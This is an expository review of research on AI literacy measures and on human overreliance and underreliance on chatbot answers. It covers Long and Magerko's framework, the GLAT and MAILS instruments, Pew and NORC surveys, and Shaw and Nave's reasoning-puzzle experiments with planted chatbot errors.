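# Why people check or passively accept AI outputs: uneven AI literacy, declining effort, and the training and designs meant to help

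## What it means to use AI output critically

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and carries out tasks in words. Today's chatbots are built on LLMs, and people use them to draft essays, write software, look up symptoms and settle arguments. Many of the answers are good enough to act on, but some are wrong, and the reader often has only a few seconds to decide whether to trust one. Using AI output critically means basing that decision on reasons relevant to whether the answer is right.

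ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. In yearly surveys of British undergraduates, the share using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, cite these figures and conclude that a teacher now learns very little from knowing whether a student uses AI. A student who tests each suggestion before using it and one who submits the text unread both count as users.

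Two groups of researchers, working mostly separately, have studied the difference between those students. Education researchers write about AI literacy, while psychologists and engineers who study how people work with machines write about reliance.

### Knowing about AI and judging an answer

*AI literacy* is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and evaluate AI systems. A lot of later work builds on *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which reviewed 150 documents, including textbooks, university syllabi and opinion polls. The paper defines AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI technologies critically, communicating and collaborating with AI, and using it as a tool online, at home and at work. It lists seventeen competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it.

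None of the seventeen competencies involves checking whether a particular AI answer is correct. Most are knowledge about AI, such as recognising which devices use it, describing the steps of machine learning, knowing what a sensor does and setting out the ethical disputes. The fifth comes closest to judgment, since it involves knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well and using that knowledge to choose between AI and human skill. But that choice concerns a type of task rather than a particular answer. The omission is hardly a fault in a paper that came out more than two years before ChatGPT, though it makes the definition less useful now. Knowledge of AI's strengths and weaknesses also goes out of date. In 2020 Long and Magerko could write that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, but a student who memorised that rule then would be unwise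 to apply it in 2026.

*What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?* (Lee and Yu, 2026) summarises a 2021 review by Ng and colleagues, which sorted earlier scholarship into four categories: understanding AI, using it, evaluating it and considering its ethical issues. In this scheme, evaluating includes analysing what an AI system produces and justifying what one decides to do with it.

People can know how AI works without having good judgment about its output, or the reverse. Someone may be able to explain how a model learns from data and still paste its answer into a report without reading it. A nurse who could not define machine learning may see at once that a suggested dose is ten times too high. This is a problem for tests of AI literacy, because a quiz can measure knowledge far more easily than judgment.

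### Trust, reliance and the vocabulary of automation

*Reliance* means acting on an AI output, while trust is an attitude. A driver may distrust a navigation app but follow it anyway because the only alternative is an old paper map. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

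In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who described themselves as more inclined to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the link was loose. The correlation was .425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. A survey in which people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence about what they do with the next answer they get.

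*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, as when a traveller visits a closed museum because a chatbot listed it as open. *Underreliance* is rejecting an output that is right, as when a motorist ignores a correct translation of a parking sign and is fined. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. The distinction between over- and underreliance is older than LLMs. Parasuraman and Riley described misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures in 1997, according to the short history of the field in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

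The terms *automation bias* and *automation complacency* come from studies of pilots supervising autopilots and operators monitoring industrial plants. In 1981, Earl Wiener asked at a corporate aviation safety seminar whether "complacency" was a useful word for air safety. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself, as when a writer accepts a spellchecker's replacement without checking that it is the word they meant. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it usually works, as when a driver stops watching the road after an hour of faultless lane-keeping.

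Researchers had mostly treated bias and complacency as separate problems until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Under this explanation, an operator who misses a fault may be working hard on another task.

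The remaining terms describe the user's own thinking. *Cognitive offloading* is handing part of a mental task to an external tool. It can be sensible, as with a shopping list, but it becomes more worrying as it approaches what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. *Need for cognition* is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, measured as a personality trait. People high in it tend to dislike being told the answer to a crossword clue.

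*Metacognition* is judging and steering one's own thinking, such as recognizing which of one's exam answers were guesses. It matters for reliance because a person who disagrees with an AI has to judge their own answer as well as the AI's. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to predict incomes from personal profiles with an AI's help, and compared how sure each person was with how often that person was right. A worse match was associated with more overreliance (a correlation of .34) and more underreliance (.40). Differences in skill may explain some of this, because people who are bad at predicting incomes also tend to make more of both errors.

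### Why a wrong answer is hard to see

LLM errors are seldom as obvious as a navigation app directing a driver into a lake. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how LLMs present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as true content, and how readers readily take that polish as a sign of reliability. Current models also do not reliably signal when they are unsure. Users are even less likely to question an answer that is mostly right but wrong in one part, or one that leans towards what they already believed.

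Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six LLM-generated citations to cases that did not exist. An invented citation can include party names, a court and a year, just as a real one does, so reading it more closely would not help much. The lawyers would have had to look the cases up. The same is true of LLM errors more generally, so telling people to read carefully is not enough. They need to check the answer against something outside it, such as their own knowledge, a second source or a fresh calculation.

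### Counting both errors

For a question with a right answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Each row gives one rate. The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user accepted. The underreliance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the user rejected.

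A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. An AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When users reject an answer, they work it out themselves and are right half the time. User A accepts everything. User B is wary and rejects 20 answers, of which 10 were wrong. User C rejects 18, of which 16 were wrong. User D distrusts AI on principle and rejects every second answer without looking at it.

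| User | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 80 |
| C | 2 | 16 | 20% | 2.5% | 87 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 65 |

Rejecting a wrong answer gains half a point on average, because the answer would have scored nothing and the user solves half of such questions. Rejecting a right answer loses half a point on average. The final score is therefore 80 plus half the difference between wrong and right answers rejected. User B tells right from wrong better than chance, rejecting half of the errors and only an eighth of the right answers, but does 20 questions by hand and still gets the same score as the credulous User A. User D catches as many errors as User B but scores 15 points lower because they reject more right answers. Rejecting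 answers raises the score only when enough of the rejected answers are wrong, and how many is enough depends on the user's own ability. Someone who could solve 90% of the rejected questions would score higher than User A even if only one in five rejected answers was wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a more general version for decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, where overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. Final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person follows. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, expected accuracy is 58%, because they follow 70% of the correct recommendations (49% of all cases) and override 30% of the wrong ones (9% of all cases). In this setting, such a person can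 expect at best to match the AI's accuracy, and only by accepting every recommendation.

A single combined score can hide whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice or only accepted more right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants relied on the AI more appropriately when it explained its advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from accepting more of the right advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

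Published rates also need careful reading, because researchers count different things. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed measure. Ten of the studies follow a scheme that counts it as overreliance when a person has already settled on a wrong answer and the AI then gives the same one. Another ten follow a scheme that leaves this case out, reasonably, because the AI changed nothing. Ma, Wang and colleagues count wrong final decisions after wrong advice. In a two-option task, this is the same as counting acceptances of wrong advice, but with more options a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. User C accepted 4 of the 20 wrong answers and rejected 16, but then got about 8 of those 16 wrong unaided, so this formula would put C's overreliance rate at about 60% instead of 20%.

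### Accepting, adapting and the reasons for either

Much of what people ask chatbots to do does not fit the table. In academic writing, as Hossain and Nawmi point out, there is no single recommendation to accept or reject and no answer key to score it against. The student and the system produce a text together over many exchanges. A student who visibly reworks the AI's suggestion may not have thought about it any harder than one who accepts it unchanged.

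Lee and Yu tested that assumption. They built a chatbot for course projects and gave it to 44 students at two universities in the southern United States, most of them taking a master's course in instructional technology. After receiving a suggestion, students had to choose "accept" or "adapt" and write why. Lee and Yu also scored the students on information evaluation, using an existing scale of how critically people examine the relevance, credibility and logic of AI responses.

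Students who adapted the suggestions averaged 1.61 on that scale, and those who accepted them averaged 1.44. The difference is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and could easily be due to chance (p = .649), so the students who adapted the suggestions were not detectably more critical. They were, however, less satisfied with the output, rating their satisfaction at 4.14, compared with 4.63 among those who accepted it.

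The students' written reasons make this easier to believe. Both adapters and acceptors considered more than accuracy, including whether a suggestion was complete, relevant to the assignment, right for the audience, workable, original, fair and ethical. One adapter had checked the response for relevance and accuracy against the course material. Some acceptors explained what a suggestion had helped them see in their own draft, but another wrote only that the responses were "appropriate and helpful", which doesn't show whether that student had thought carefully about them.

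The statistical result is weak evidence on its own. The reported standard errors imply 16 acceptors and 28 adapters, and a comparison of groups that small could miss a real advantage for adapters of as much as three-quarters of a standard deviation. Students had no button for rejecting a suggestion outright, and nobody established which suggestions were good. The chatbot also required a justification every time, so even the acceptors had to stop and give a reason, which ordinary chatbots do not ask for.

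Still, Lee and Yu's conclusion that critical use lies in the reasoning behind a decision, not in the decision itself, does not depend on their t-test. It also follows from the table, because accepting a right answer is correct, and a user who rewords a wrong answer has still accepted it. Hossain and Nawmi reached a compatible result with a questionnaire for 382 American undergraduates. They found that critical evaluation of AI text and wholesale dependence on it were separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of a single scale. Knowing how much of the writing a student hands over to AI is therefore not enough to know how closely that student checks the output.

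## How AI literacy is measured and how unevenly it is spread

Researchers measure AI literacy either by asking people to rate their own abilities or by giving them a test scored on correct answers. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, cites a 2024 review by Lintner that found 13 self-rating scales and only three scored tests. More scored tests have appeared since. It still matters which kind of measure a claim about AI literacy is based on, because a person's result on one is a very poor guide to their result on the other.

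### Rating oneself

The best-documented self-rating questionnaire is the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS). *MAILS* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes 60 items on AI literacy and 12 on psychological skills such as learning, problem solving and regulating one's emotions around AI. Its developers tested them on 300 German-speaking adults. Koch and Carolus (2024), in *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale*, cut the questionnaire to ten statements, which people rate from 0 (hardly able at all) to 10 (almost perfect).

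One of the ten reads, "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my decisions." This is close to the ability needed for appropriate reliance, but it is very hard to rate in oneself. A 10 could come from a very careful user or a very careless one, because people who have noticed an AI swaying them may rate themselves lower, while those swayed without noticing have no reason to.

Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence. A school planning a course, for example, may want to know how nervous its teachers are about AI.

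### Answering questions

The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (*GLAT*, 2024) wrote 25, tried them on 200 students and dropped five that did too little to separate strong students from weak ones. In one of the remaining questions, an AI tool has summarised a research paper as linking screen time to shorter attention spans in children. Students choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, compare it with a second AI's summary, or check the original paper. The correct answer is to check the original paper, which 72% of the students chose. Only 27% knew that an LLM generates text by predicting the next word, about the share expected from guessing among four options.

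*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes the development and testing of the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), a 51-question test for adults. The test covers generative AI, ethics and technical knowledge. One question is about which type of algorithm would best predict how many games a basketball team will win this season (the answer is regression). SAIL4ALL, another test for adults, covers four broad themes and has two versions, one with true/false answers and one in which people rate how much they agree. Verí points out that the test's structure is a reason not to combine the theme scores into one total.

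Technical questions can measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, object that some GLAT questions depend on terms such as "token", the unit of text that an LLM processes. A schoolteacher may use AI sensibly in class without knowing the word. Answers also go out of date. Students earn a mark on GLAT for knowing that an LLM is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately, because its training data stop at a cutoff date. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so a student who knows current products well could lose that mark. Jin and colleagues expected the test to need updating.

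The main evidence that GLAT scores matter in practice comes from 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds. Jin and colleagues asked them to interpret charts of how two nurses divided their time and attention in a simulated ward, first alone and then with new data and a chatbot to help. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better on the chatbot-assisted task, after controlling for their unaided score, general skill with charts and self-rated ability with ChatGPT. Higher self-ratings predicted slightly worse performance (−0.16), but chance could explain that.

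This evidence for GLAT is encouraging but not strong. The result was only just statistically significant (p = .040), and skill with charts mattered more (0.32). The students were also scored on the finished task, and the chatbot errors they caught or missed were not counted separately. Those with high GLAT scores may have done better because they wrote better prompts, without checking the answers any more closely.

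### How little the two kinds agree

Several research teams have given the same people both a questionnaire and a test. Verí collected the correlations, including some between two scored tests.

| Measures compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AICOS and another scored test | 514 | .58 |
| AICOS and MAILS | 514 | .04 |
| Short AICOS and another scored test | 2,131 | .59 |
| Short AICOS and short MAILS | 2,131 | .05 |
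| An earlier scored test and MAILS | 120 | .21 |

Verí pooled the three comparisons that involve MAILS, with 2,765 people in total, and got a correlation of .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 0.3%.

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .055 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher test score about 52% of the time. At the top of Verí's interval the figure is about 55%, and at the bottom it is slightly less than half. Between two scored tests, which correlate at .58, the person who scores higher on one also scores higher on the other about 70% of the time. That agreement between tests rules out the explanation that the tests are just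 noisy.

Verí sets out the limits of the pooled figure. All three studies come from one research program and used MAILS or its short form with German speakers. The largest, which carries 77% of the weight, reports a correlation of .05 with a p-value of .11, but with 2,131 people that correlation should give a p-value of about .02. The discrepancy is unexplained. The numbers would fit if only about 1,000 people had answered both questionnaires, or if the correlation had been nearer .03. Either way, the correlation would be very weak. Without that study, the estimate rises to .107, but the interval runs from −.747 to .828, which is too wide to be useful.

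MAILS and the tests also differ in what they cover, which is another reason for caution. Two of the ten statements in the short form are about designing or programming AI applications, and one is about coping when AI is frustrating or frightening. A person could rate themselves accurately on all of these and still do badly on questions about machine learning.

Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by building a questionnaire and a test on the same framework, and gave both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. In the questionnaire, they rated statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." In the test, they answered questions about classroom situations, such as which task called for a chatbot setting that makes its output more varied. The 12 correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from .07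 to .24. Teachers' ratings of how well they evaluate AI correlated at only .10 with their scores on evaluating what AI can do. Matching the content may have helped a little, but even in the most closely correlated pair, the two measures shared less than 6% of their variation.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six groups. One group of 43 teachers (15%) rated themselves highly but scored low, while another 59 (20%) rated themselves low but scored near average. The analysis compared each teacher with the rest of the sample, so it can't show whether teachers as a whole overestimate themselves. In a separate analysis of the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy before, 75 fell into a mildly overconfident group. No such group appeared among those who hadn't. A short course might raise confidence faster than knowledge, though a single survey can't establish that.

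In practice, an employer who picked staff for AI training by their low self-ratings would do little better than drawing names from a hat.

### What students know

The largest set of GLAT scores comes from two American universities. Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, tested new students in 2025, before they had any formal university teaching about AI. At Auburn University, 3,709 students averaged 63% correct, and at James Madison University, 3,037 averaged 54%. Guessing alone would earn 25%, so if students picked at random when they didn't know an answer, they knew about 51% and 39% of the answers, respectively.

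Students planning to major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics outscored the rest by less than half a point out of 20 at each university. Finney and colleagues note that a new student's major reflects what they hope to study more than what they have studied. They also describe an earlier test of more than 1,200 students at six German universities, in which computer science and engineering students scored higher. American universities probably shouldn't expect new engineering students to arrive knowing more about AI than new history students, but a gap may open later.

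The American scores are rough estimates of what the students knew. The test didn't count towards anything, and the students took it remotely with nobody watching. Some probably clicked through without much thought, which would lower the average, and others could have asked a chatbot for the answers, which would raise it.

Carelessness could also explain why the 61 students who said they always rely on AI for academic work averaged only 6.9 out of 20. Finney and colleagues connect low literacy with overuse, but a student who picked every answer at random would score about 5 and would choose "always" one time in five. Across the whole sample, how often students used AI had almost no relationship with their scores (a correlation of −.04).

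In the one comparison between countries, Hornberger and colleagues (2025) gave a general AI literacy test to more than 1,500 university students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Finney and colleagues, the students got about half the questions right. The Americans scored lowest but reported more confidence in their own ability with AI.

### Gaps in use, knowledge and checking

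Discussions of an "AI divide" tend to conflate gaps in who uses AI, who understands it and who checks its answers. Researchers have measured some of these gaps much more than others.

AI use is by far the best covered topic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, a nationally representative sample of US adults. It found that 49% used chatbots, including 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those 65 and older. The share was 41% among people with lower incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. Men and women were almost equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), although more men used them every day (27% against 20%).

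In a nationally representative poll of 1,090 Americans in November 2025, 78% of those with at least a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those with a high school education or less (NORC, *AI Adoption Report*, 2026).

People who don't use AI may be uninterested rather than unable. Six in ten non-users in the Pew survey gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) put 40.5% of non-users in a group that either didn't know chatbots existed or couldn't use them. Lessons might help that group start using chatbots, but they would do less for people who have looked at chatbots and decided against them.

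Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in 2025. Older people, women, people with lower incomes and people without degrees were each less likely to use chatbots, with the other characteristics held equal. The gap between men and women grew with age, from 5 percentage points among those under 35 to 17 points among those 65 and over, after also adjusting for experience with older tools such as machine translation. These figures are less reliable than the American ones because respondents volunteered through social media, messaging apps and newspapers. Graduates made up 69% of the sample but about 15% of the population. Weighting by age, gender and region left the results essentially unchanged, but those weights did not correct for education.

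Differences in knowledge are much harder to measure, because large surveys usually ask about confidence or familiarity instead. In the Pew survey, about three in ten adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of those 65 and older. These are shares of all adults, and most older adults don't use chatbots. Among users only, the figures work out to roughly 45% and 26%. All these figures are self-ratings, so they can't establish which age group knows more.

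Gender gaps also depend on the measure. More men than women told Pew they were confident (22% against 15%). On scored tests, men did better on AICOS in the sample of German-speaking adults, while women did better on GLAT at both American universities, by just over half a point out of 20. Savoldi and colleagues found that training raised women's self-rated literacy less than men's, which could mean that women learned less or that they judged themselves more strictly.

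Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2025 Ipsos survey in which only half of the Italians who had heard of AI said they truly understood it, placing Italy 29th out of 30 countries. The ranking may reflect less knowledge among Italians, more modesty, or both. The American students combined low scores with high confidence, which shows how such a ranking could put countries in the wrong order.

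The 12-question short form of AICOS comes closest to a population measure of AI knowledge. Verí describes norms based on 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. Scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15%. That is a wide spread for such a short test, but the norms cover only German speakers. The Pew and NORC figures include no comparable measure because they are all self-reported.

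None of these surveys observed whether people check AI answers. NORC asked about trust, which is only loosely connected with what people do. It found that 61% of people with at least a bachelor's degree had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. In a 2026 test of 800 Israeli internet users, which Verí reviews, Klein-Avraham and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI's social side and about how to judge knowledge claims trusted generative AI less. More schooling and more knowledge of AI therefore don't necessarily shift trust in the same direction.

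Test scores don't measure whether people check AI outputs in practice. Most students in Jin and colleagues' sample knew that they should compare an AI summary with the original paper, but they needed only one click to choose that answer. Making the comparison for a real assignment requires finding and reading the paper.

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale asks people about their habits instead of their ability, which brings it closer to measuring behaviour. Lau and colleagues (2026) developed it in six studies with 1,341 people. Its 13 statements cover verifying answers, wanting to understand them and reflecting on responsible use. They report that people with higher scores used more varied ways of verifying claims and judged the claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool. Self-ratings may therefore be more informative when people describe what they do than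 when they rate their own ability. But this work does not provide a figure for the general population, and finding out whether knowing about AI makes people check more requires experiments that record what they do.

### Supervising AI that acts

Almost all of these instruments are designed for situations where an AI system produces an answer and a person reads it. AI agents also carry out tasks, such as changing files, running software or sending messages. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder has to decide beforehand what it may delete, notice if it starts following a plan that no longer makes sense, and know how to restore the last good version. When the agent reports that it has finished, they need to check the folder rather than rely on the report.

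Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set of such skills, which includes granting an agent only the access it needs, having someone or something other than the agent review the work, and keeping several agents from interfering with each other. Covering the full set is a demanding standard, and some instruments cover parts of it. Verí did not search every database, so a suitable test may exist outside the review. Verí also judged what each instrument covers without a second reader.

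Finney and colleagues added three questions to their survey of new students about how agentic AI differs from other AI and what its main challenges are. Between 41% and 49% of the students answered each question correctly. A student who answered all three correctly might still use an agent carelessly, for example by giving it permission to delete a whole folder.

Testing people on realistic tasks is more promising. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test of whether workers outside information technology can use AI to do their jobs, make informed decisions and deal with problems. According to Verí, the researchers tried it in a US Navy robotics training program, where a job simulation revealed more about applied AI literacy than general tests did. They also asked one group of trainees whether they had ever disagreed with an AI system, and asked for examples. But the test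 is specific to that setting and has no norms for comparing other workers.

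## How an answer comes to be accepted without checking

People who use a chatbot have several chances to avoid a mistake. They first decide whether to ask at all. If they ask, an answer arrives, usually within seconds and in confident prose, and they may or may not notice something that seems wrong. If they have a doubt, they can look for evidence, ask the chatbot again or let the doubt go. A user who never feels a doubt needs different help from one who feels it and then drops it.

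### Intuition, deliberation and a third system

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add System 3, which is reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI system.

Suppose a shopper sees a coat for £80 after a 20% discount and wants to know the original price. The intuitive answer is £96, which is £80 plus 20%, but it is wrong because 20% off £96 leaves £76.80. In two-system theories, System 2, or deliberate thinking, gets involved when a person notices a conflict or feels uncertain. A shopper who senses that something is off will therefore deliberate and should arrive at £100, while one who notices nothing will answer £96.

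A chatbot adds more routes to an answer. A shopper who works out that the original price must be 80 divided by 0.8, and has the chatbot do the division, is offloading but still doing the reasoning. A shopper who asks for the original price and repeats the reply after barely a thought has surrendered, in Shaw and Nave's terms. They call it "autopilot" when the person doesn't think about the question at all, as when someone pastes the question in without reading it. Other routes are mixed, such as checking the reply and then adopting it.

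If the chatbot replies £100, the shopper who offloaded and the one who surrendered get the same answer, but they would have responded differently to a reply of £96. This makes surrender hard to observe, because a researcher can see it only when the AI is wrong, and even then has to guess what the person was thinking.

Shaw and Nave argue that psychology needs a third system because the older theories assume that all thinking happens inside the head. An AI answer can arrive before the user has formed an intuition and remove the reason to deliberate, or it can prompt deliberation by contradicting what the user expected. A sceptic could reply that two systems are enough, since "take the chatbot's word for it" is a rule of thumb and System 1 already includes many of those. Both accounts predict that people's accuracy will rise and fall with the AI's, so the experiments below don't depend on which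 is right.

### Reasoning puzzles with planted errors

For Study 1, Shaw and Nave recruited 359 people through a university laboratory and gave them seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Like the coat puzzle, each has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Of the participants, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way.

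| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The accuracy figures in the table include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did open it, they followed wrong advice about four times in five, though they rejected wrong advice almost three times as often as right advice (20.2% against 7.3%).

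About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people with access to it got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, five percentage points more than people working alone. The chatbot still helped a little on average because its right answers raised scores more than its wrong answers lowered them.

Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 77.0%, against 65.3% for those without it. If these ratings are read as predicted scores, both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident than the rest (p = .202), which suggests they hadn't noticed most of the errors.

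### When time is short

Study 2 had 485 participants, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, placed at random, which showed how well they did alone. Shaw and Nave then split the participants into those who used the chatbot at least twice and those who used it once or never.

| Puzzles answered correctly | No time limit | 30 seconds |
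|---|---|---|
| The one puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who rarely or never used the AI | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| People who used the AI, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| People who used the AI, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

There was no sign that a time limit made people ask the chatbot more often or question it less. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it, and followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The time limit lowered scores with or without the chatbot.

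Correct advice made up for much of the lost time. With a 30-second limit, regular users who got correct answers from the chatbot scored more than twice as high as people without it. These users chose to consult the chatbot, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the groups. Still, someone with a deadline and a usually accurate AI would have good reason to ask it.

### How much of this was surrender

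Shaw and Nave combined the trials from their experiments and sorted every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. In 73.2% of cases the person followed the chatbot's answer, which they counted as surrender. In 19.7% the person rejected it and solved the puzzle, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

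These labels are based on outcomes, although the theory is about how people think. Someone who worked through the coat puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot would count as having surrendered, even though they had done their own reasoning. Someone who ignored the chatbot and solved the puzzle alone would count as having offloaded, even though they had not used its help. The 73.2% is therefore a poor measure of how often people had stopped thinking, though it is a good measure of how often they accepted wrong answers.

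Shaw and Nave report that a 30-second time limit increased surrender relative to offloading. But most of the change came from people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one. Such cases rose by about 8 points to 13.8%, while successful rejections fell by about 12 points to 6.2%. People under the time limit may have been just as suspicious of the chatbot but had too little time to find the right answer.

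The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach on their own, so many participants would have been wrong anyway. In Study 1, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles it applied to, including those on which people never opened the chat. If access made no difference when the chat stayed unopened, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, or about 27 points on those puzzles. The assumption is reasonable, since people in Study 2 who rarely used the chatbot did about as well as they would have without it. So out of 100 people who saw a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, but only about 27 of those 80 would otherwise have been right.

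The harm was therefore about a third of what the 79.8% figure might suggest. The other 53 or so still missed an error, but it was hard for them to spot because the chatbot was confirming what they already thought. If the chatbot had priced the coat at £250, far more people would probably have objected. The experiment tested errors that look right to the person reading them. These are some of the most dangerous errors, but people would not necessarily accept four out of five errors of every kind.

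### When checking is worth the trouble

A more basic objection is that accepting an answer without checking can be sensible. Most people don't verify a train time or a dictionary definition, and doing so would waste a lot of time. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

A simple rule makes the objection more precise. Let *a* be the chance that the AI's answer is right, *d* the chance that a check will catch and repair an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

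(1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose an error would take an hour to fix, and a five-minute check catches half of all errors. If the AI is right 70% of the time, checking prevents an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 minutes of rework, which is more than the five minutes it takes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking prevents only 3 minutes of rework, so the user is better off accepting the answer. The two sides are equal when the AI is right about 83% of the time.

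That balance point moves a lot when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Checking pays if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| None (*d* = 0.5, *L* = 60 minutes, *c* = 5 minutes) | 83% |
| An error costs ten hours | 98% |
| A check takes one minute | 97% |
| A check catches only one error in ten | 17% |

In the last row, someone who can hardly ever spot an error gains very little from looking for one, so the people with the weakest judgment have the least reason to check. Telling them to be more careful makes them spend more time without raising *d*. Making answers easier to check is more promising. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people followed wrong advice less when an explanation helped them verify it.

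The rule leaves out right answers that the user wrongly rejects. Suppose that at 70% accuracy, checking leads the user to replace one right answer in ten with a wrong one, and each of these mistakes also wastes an hour. That loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 60 = 4.2 minutes on average and cuts the benefit of checking from 9 minutes to 4.8, which is less than the time the check takes.

Under this rule, it is unclear whether the participants in Study 1 should have checked the chatbot's answers. Checking a puzzle answer takes only a few seconds, but Shaw and Nave paid for right answers only in their third experiment, so people in the first lost almost nothing by making a mistake. They also didn't know that the chatbot was wrong half the time. If they assumed it was as reliable as the ChatGPT they used at home, accepting its answers was reasonable, but based on a false belief that the experimenters had encouraged.

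But the rule also shows why doubt is valuable. When an AI is right 90% of the time, checking every answer wastes time. Suppose, though, that the user doubts half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, they will doubt 14, and 5 of those will be wrong. Checking a doubted answer saves nearly 11 minutes on average, more than twice the time it takes, while checking one of the other 86 saves less than 2. So a user with even a moderately good sense of when something is off can accept most answers without checking and save time by checking only the ones they doubt.

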